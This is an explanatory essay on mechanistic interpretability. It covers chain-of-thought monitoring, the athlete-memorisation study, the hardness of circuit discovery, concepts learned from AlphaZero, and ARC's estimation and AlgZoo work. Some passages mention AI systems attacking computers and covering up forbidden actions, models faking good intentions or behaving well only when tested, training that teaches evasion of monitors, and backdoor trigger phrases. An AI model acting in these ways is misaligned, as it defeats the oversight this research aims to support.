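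DeepMind recommends reading a model's written reasoning before trying anything more complicated, and this settled the shutdown case. But Lindsey expects such reading to become less reliable, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent incidents, in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, have also created a demand for investigators who can find out what a model was "thinking" at the time. If Lindsey is right, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and even imperfect methods for reading activations will become more valuable, whether or not they improve.

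Interest in understanding whole networks continues. Cammarata believes the prospects are far better than he had feared, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with his employer, Goodfire.

### Complete or rough understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, is the fullest recent defence of the older goal. It compares low-effort methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is well-intentioned or that it is only pretending to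 be.

The essay's other main argument is that a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Understanding the mechanism would give the developer a better chance of noticing in advance.

The essay also argues that ambitious work has clear measures of progress. Researchers can replace activations with values simulated from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance remains. By the strictest such measures, every existing method scores zero. The author concludes that there is plenty of room to measure improvement, though the scores could equally mean that the goal is out of reach. As evidence of progress, the essay contrasts the 26 attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit with the handful of neurons and channels in the circuits of OpenAI's sparse models. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect,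 because OpenAI trained those models to be readable.

One commenter questioned what complete understanding could mean, since a model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Perhaps a person needs only enough detail to answer one question at a time, but some unexamined part of the model could still invalidate the answer. If a reasonably robust answer will do, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may teach it to evade the monitor, which limits how far they can rely on any simple signal. Someone who understood the cause of the alarms could correct it directly.

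Marks argues that if precise explanations are ever going to be useful, vague and approximate ones should already be useful, so researchers should look for situations in which a little understanding helps a lot. This seems right for finding a problem, where one good clue may be enough. It is less convincing for showing that a model has no hidden problem, because any part that a rough explanation leaves out could contain one.

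He thinks most of the value lies in cases where nobody can collect the data a probe would need. Suppose a model has learned to tell people what they believe instead of what it has worked out. Human labels can't easily separate the two, because people label whatever they believe as correct. Someone who could read the features involved might still tell them apart and switch one off. SHIFT was meant as a small demonstration of this idea, but deleting gendered words worked, so the idea needs a harder demonstration.

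## Does every behaviour have an explanation short enough for a person?

Researchers who aim to understand a network completely assume that it contains something a person could understand. Better tools will not help if a behaviour has no explanation that a person could grasp, and there are four reasons why it might not. The behaviour may have no short explanation, or it may have one that takes too long to find. The explanation may depend on concepts that people have no words for. Or every part may be easy to follow while the whole is too large for anyone to hold in mind.

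### Facts that do not compress

Some language models can repeat canary strings, which are random codes that people put into a dataset to check later whether a developer trained on it. The first half of a random code gives no clue to the second half, so a model that completes the code has memorised it.

A counting argument shows why such behaviour has no short explanation. Suppose that 1,500 athletes each play one of three sports, and that their names give no hint of which. There are 3¹⁵⁰⁰ possible assignments, so a plain list of each athlete's sport takes about 2,377 bits (1,500 × log₂3). Fewer than 2²³⁵⁷ descriptions are shorter than 2,357 bits, so fewer than one assignment in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the list.

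In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a similar task. Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the team tried to explain how it does this for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

The team could easily describe much of how the model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. Early attention layers bring the first name to the position of the last name. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then turn the two names into activations from which a simple probe can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. But the team could not explain how the five MLP layers tell one athlete from another.

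One hypothesis was that the first few of these layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. If so, a probe on the early layers should do no better than chance on names outside its training examples. Instead, its accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. That ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis, but the team could neither confirm nor refute many looser versions, and gave up after six or seven person-months. It had also trained small networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew everything about the task.

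Google DeepMind's explanation for the failure starts from what a readable intermediate step would be. It would represent some property that several athletes share and that has a bearing on their sport. But anyone who knew of such a property could use it to guess a new athlete's sport, so the task would not be pure memorisation. Here is an invented example with two neurons, in which a positive sum means basketball and a negative one means baseball:

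| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | −1 | 2 | Basketball |
| George Brett | −2 | 1 | −1 | Baseball |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 3 | 2 | Basketball |
| Babe Ruth | 1 | −2 | −1 | Baseball |

Neuron 1 is positive for Jordan and Ruth, and neuron 2 for Brett and Duncan. Neither pair has anything relevant in common. The only accurate description of each neuron is its column of numbers, and adding up the columns only reproduces the list of athletes and sports.

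The researchers do not consider this argument fully rigorous, and it does not rule out that the lookup has some readable organisation, such as one neuron per athlete. But that layout would use neurons very inefficiently, and nothing in training favours it.

Recalling most real facts is not pure memorisation. To form an English plural, one can add "s" and memorise exceptions such as "child". An athlete's last name gives some information about the sport, perhaps because names differ between cultures. For tasks like these, a person can hope to understand the rule but will have to accept a list of exceptions. One can also ask *why*, rather than *how*, the model gives an answer. One way to answer this is with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output.

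Shone and Dunlap later found that the neurons involved in a fact mostly represent related concepts, but this may not refute the 2023 argument. A neuron can represent basketball because an earlier part of the model has already looked up the sport, and the 2023 argument is compatible with readable features from that point on. The difficult step is getting from "Michael" and "Jordan" to anything about basketball.

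The 2023 team recommends treating these layers as a table and studying how the rest of the model uses its output. This seems reasonable in most cases, since an auditor checking whether a model is deceiving people doesn't really need to know how it stores the sports of 1,500 athletes. But if someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, that phrase is also a memorised item, and the auditor would want to know that it is in the table.

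### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find a short explanation of a multilayer perceptron's behaviour when one exists. They call a circuit sufficient for an input if it still produces the network's output after everything else in the network is removed.

Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, even for a single input. A method that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, could be used to solve a large family of other problems for which no such method is known. Finding the smallest circuit that works for *every* input appears to be even harder, because just checking a candidate can require going through all the inputs. Many of these problems stay hard when the network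 or the circuit is restricted in various ways, or when an approximate answer is good enough.

A more modest request can be easy to meet, such as finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably does not, so if neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, at some point a single removal makes the output wrong. To find such a point, a researcher can test the network with half the neurons removed, then keep halving the remaining range. This takes 19 tests for the 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, though thousands of them may contribute nothing.

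The hardness results describe the worst case. Theorists prove them by showing how to turn any case of a known hard problem into a network whose smallest circuit would give the solution. These networks have little in common with trained ones. Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for a network of three neurons. Developers still train networks with billions of weights every day because they don't need the best possible weights. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they seldom need the smallest possible circuit.

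Search may still be hard in practice. Without a guarantee, a researcher who has found a circuit can't be sure that there isn't a simpler or more complete one. GPT-2's backup heads and the thousands of rival explanations of the XOR network show that this is a real concern. But the theorems give no reason to think that the circuits in ordinary networks can't be found.

### Concepts without names

A network may also use concepts that people lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim treat this as a communication problem and propose inventing new words. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise. Interpretability researchers already do this to some extent. For example, "induction head" is a new name for something that people first saw inside networks.

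One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary, freezes all the existing weights, and trains only the new word's embedding on examples of what it should mean. One word made this way controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes them more varied. Both show that people can teach a word to a model. Understanding a network depends on whether a model can teach a new concept to people, which these words don't show because people already had the concepts of length and variety.

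A follow-up by Hewitt and other colleagues gives a small example of that direction. They asked a model for synonyms of a new word that stood for very short answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". No person would use "lack" in that sense, but asking the model for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter.

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in its activations by comparing the line of play it chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. If z stands for the activations along a line, they searched for a direction v with

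v · z(chosen) > v · z(rejected)

across many positions. They then discarded most of the candidates. To be kept, a concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. It also had to be teachable, which they tested by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few example positions and checking whether it then chose better moves in other positions that involved the same concept.

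In the final experiment, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then worked on new positions chosen for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though by very different amounts. There was no comparison group that studied other positions, so some of the gain could have come from practice or easier puzzles, and four people are too few to say much about its size.

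Despite these weaknesses, the experiment makes it hard to argue that people cannot learn a concept merely because it has no name. The grandmasters worked from positions and moves, without a definition. But they learned when to play a certain kind of move, not how AlphaZero computes it. They were also among the best players in the world, and a concept that only they can learn, after seeing many examples, would be of limited use to a regulator.

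### Too many parts

Even if researchers could describe every part of a model, an explanation of one prediction could be very long. By inneratom-ai's measurements, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict a single token. One 15-word sentence about each neuron would add up to 4.3 million words, about as long as 45 novels, and would still leave out how the neurons affect each other. Hilton objected to the neuron essay because of this same gap between describing the parts and explaining the whole.

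Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that the search for mechanisms rests on a mistaken assumption. They wrote shortly after Google DeepMind had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They compare a neural network to complex systems such as the weather or an ant colony, whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions, and forecasters do not predict storms by following individual molecules. They also argue that a large model takes up so much storage because what it has learned cannot be stated briefly, so any mechanism short enough for a person to understand would leave most of it out. They would rather work from the top down, starting with the high-level representations that affect a model's behaviour. Hendrycks had helped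 to develop methods for doing this, which resemble the probes and steering directions described earlier.

The compression argument is convincing for a whole model but much weaker for a single behaviour, which may depend on a small part of what the model has learned. The comparison with weather is also a weaker objection than it seems, because meteorologists do explain storms through mechanisms, using fronts and pressure systems instead of molecules. If the comparison holds, it is a reason for researchers to look for larger parts, not to give up on mechanisms.

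Simon and colleagues give a different answer in their case for a theory of deep learning. They accept that no theory should describe everything, since a map with all the detail of the world would be as big as the world. They propose a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse quantities from the way training works. One example is the scaling law, which relates a model's loss L to its number of weights N:

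L = L₀ + aN^(−b)

Here L₀, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b were 0.1, making a model ten times larger would reduce the loss above L₀ by about 21%. Developers use such laws to decide how large a model to train. Similar results let them tune training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

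These laws show that a system with billions of interacting parts can still follow simple rules. But they mostly describe averages, and Simon and colleagues say that the field values accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst. A scaling law predicts a model's overall loss but not which facts it will get wrong. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction using a gas, where knowing the pressure and temperature is enough for most practical purposes but not for locating a particular molecule. Predicting whether a model will do something harmful in one rare situation may be like locating that molecule.

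### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the underlying assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by neural networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on new inputs. They consider it necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

One argument for short explanations starts from the regular patterns in the world, which also appear in data about it. A network can do well on new inputs only if it has learned some of these patterns, and anything with a pattern has a description shorter than a full list of cases. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions throughout a day would be long, but an equation and a starting position can reproduce it. Purely random data has no such shorter description and is therefore incomprehensible.

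The principle covers only networks that generalise, so the memorised athletes do not refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. In practice one model generalises, memorises and uses faulty rules, often within a single behaviour, and it isn't always clear which parts the principle applies to.

A larger problem is that an explanation can be shorter than the data and still be too long for a person. The two authors note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof reduces infinitely many maps to well over a thousand cases, but a computer had to check them. A network's algorithm could likewise have real structure but no version short enough for a person to understand.

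The argument makes it likely that successful networks contain structure, but it doesn't establish how much of that structure people can understand. The evidence so far is mixed. After several years and some corrections, researchers did find an algorithm simple enough for a person to understand in the networks that add. But many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on the same kind of problem fitted neither of their descriptions. The principle also seems hard to refute, because anyone can respond to a failed search by saying that the explanation hasn't been found yet. Explanations of a few parts of a model have already helped researchers find bad training data, and they would remain useful even if nobody could understand the whole model.

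### Explanations that only a machine can use

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, no longer requires that people understand the explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation that is written in a formal language and could be as large and unreadable as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate something people care about, such as how often the network's output would be catastrophic.

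The usual way to estimate the probability of an output is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and counting how often the output occurs. Sampling is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each condition holds once in a million cases, and an explanation shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes around three million samples in total, whereas observing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

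The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, states that a suitable explanation always lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling. With N samples, the expected squared error of an average is the variance of the output divided by N. The conjecture is that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every set of weights an explanation not much longer than the weights, such that in the time it takes to run the network N times

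average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ variance / N

An explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, the full version adds a second input and requires the estimator to give a good answer on average over random choices of that input.

The conjecture is based on the idea that a surprising result must have a cause. For example, a simple calculation might suggest that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 50% of inputs, when the true figure is 49%. If this difference is too large to be luck, some structure must explain it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit use the same inputs, which makes their results correlated. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can go through the 1,024 combinations, which need no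 further explanation. Pure memorisation is much less of a problem on this approach, because nobody expects the list to have a meaning.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term that the researchers have not managed to define. Roughly, it must reason from the network's structure and never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If its explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs it tries, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, because it has seen no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, relates this rule to deception. A model might behave well whenever someone tests it, so an estimate based on its past behaviour could be badly wrong. Analysing the model one neuron at a time would not help, because any deception would lie in how the neurons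 interact. Winer wants to break the model into simple, independent pieces that cannot jointly produce something that none of them shows alone.

Compact proofs also use an explanation to reach a conclusion about a network, but they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. These estimates instead assume that the unexplained parts behave as if they were unrelated. This avoids the worst-case errors that made the guarantees so weak, but the estimates themselves come with no guarantee.

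The approach works on some networks. The simplest technique passes averages through the layers. If x is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ReLU(x) averages about 0.4. If two neurons h₁ and h₂ each have this average, and a later neuron computes 3h₁ − h₂ before its nonlinear function, we can calculate that its average at that point is about 0.8 without running the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a refined version that also tracks how the activations vary together. For sufficiently wide networks with random weights, sampling takes longer than this method to reach the same error, by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases it estimated the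 probability of an event to within 30%, even though the event was a hundred times too rare to be likely to appear with the same amount of sampling.

All of these networks were untrained. Training creates particular patterns that the method ignores, and it would need extra input specifying which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are difficult to get, even for tiny ones. The researchers hope to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms, and conjecture that this need not take much more computing power than training itself. If they are right, it would be a good answer to the worry about how much computing power the search takes, because nobody would have to search a finished network for its structure.

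People would still have to specify what to estimate. The plan needs a precise test for what counts as a catastrophe, and a model more sophisticated than the test could pass it and still cause one. The plan also needs a description of the inputs the model receives in real use, which are much messier than random numbers. A person reading an ordinary explanation may notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, but an estimator only calculates the quantity people specified.

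### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center also has a strict definition of full understanding, and its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a set of small networks on which anyone can try to achieve it. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. The best-studied ones read a sequence of numbers and must give the position of the second largest.

For two numbers, this just means finding the smaller one. The network has two neurons and ten weights. It reads x₀ and then x₁, and passes its activations from one step to the next. The researchers worked out how it does the task well enough to write a perfect version by hand:

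after x₀: h = ReLU(x₀), k = ReLU(−x₀)

after x₁: h′ = ReLU(−h + k + x₁), k′ = ReLU(h − k − x₁)

score for position 0 = h′ − k′, score for position 1 = k′ − h′

Since h − k always equals x₀, the second line simplifies to h′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and k′ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for position 0 is therefore x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number. With 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks position 0.

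The trained network's weights are slightly off, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 cases. The researchers predicted this rate from the weights with a few calculations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

To decide whether they fully understood the network, they used *surprise accounting*. Each check in an explanation costs as many bits as its result was surprising. A result with a one in two chance costs 1 bit, and one with a chance of one in 2,048 costs 11. Whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation is added to the bill. An explanation counts as full understanding if the total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training needed to arrive at this network. Here the checks came to

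14 (signs and sizes of weights) + 4 (comparisons) + 22 (two near-equalities) = 40 bits

and almost nothing was left unexplained. The researchers consider 40 bits a plausible figure for the training, so they count this network as understood. A plain list would apparently pass the same test for a network that had memorised random facts, since training would have had to select for every item on it.

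The network for three numbers has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand it, though they are less sure of this one. They do not fully understand the next one they have studied in depth, which reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time.

The researchers did find that five of the network's neurons, which have few connections to the others, track maxima, such as the largest number so far or the largest if one recent number is left out. This is a sensible way to find the second largest, because in the sequence 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out either of the others changes nothing. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The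 trained network's other eleven neurons are mostly densely connected, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. A reader who took up the challenge has since found a formula that fits four neurons well, but the researchers had already described three of them. To meet the standard, someone would also have to derive such patterns from the weights instead of observing them on examples.

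Most interpretability researchers would probably accept a less complete explanation. Someone who knows about the maxima has a fair idea of what the 432-parameter network does, even if they can't calculate that it is right 95.3% of the time. The Alignment Research Center says that its work may not count as "interpretability". But an incomplete explanation would be most likely to miss something in the remaining errors, and a language model can do this task easily. If nobody can yet account for all the errors of a network with 16 neurons, a complete explanation of a model with billions of weights is a very long way off, whether it is written for a person or a machine.
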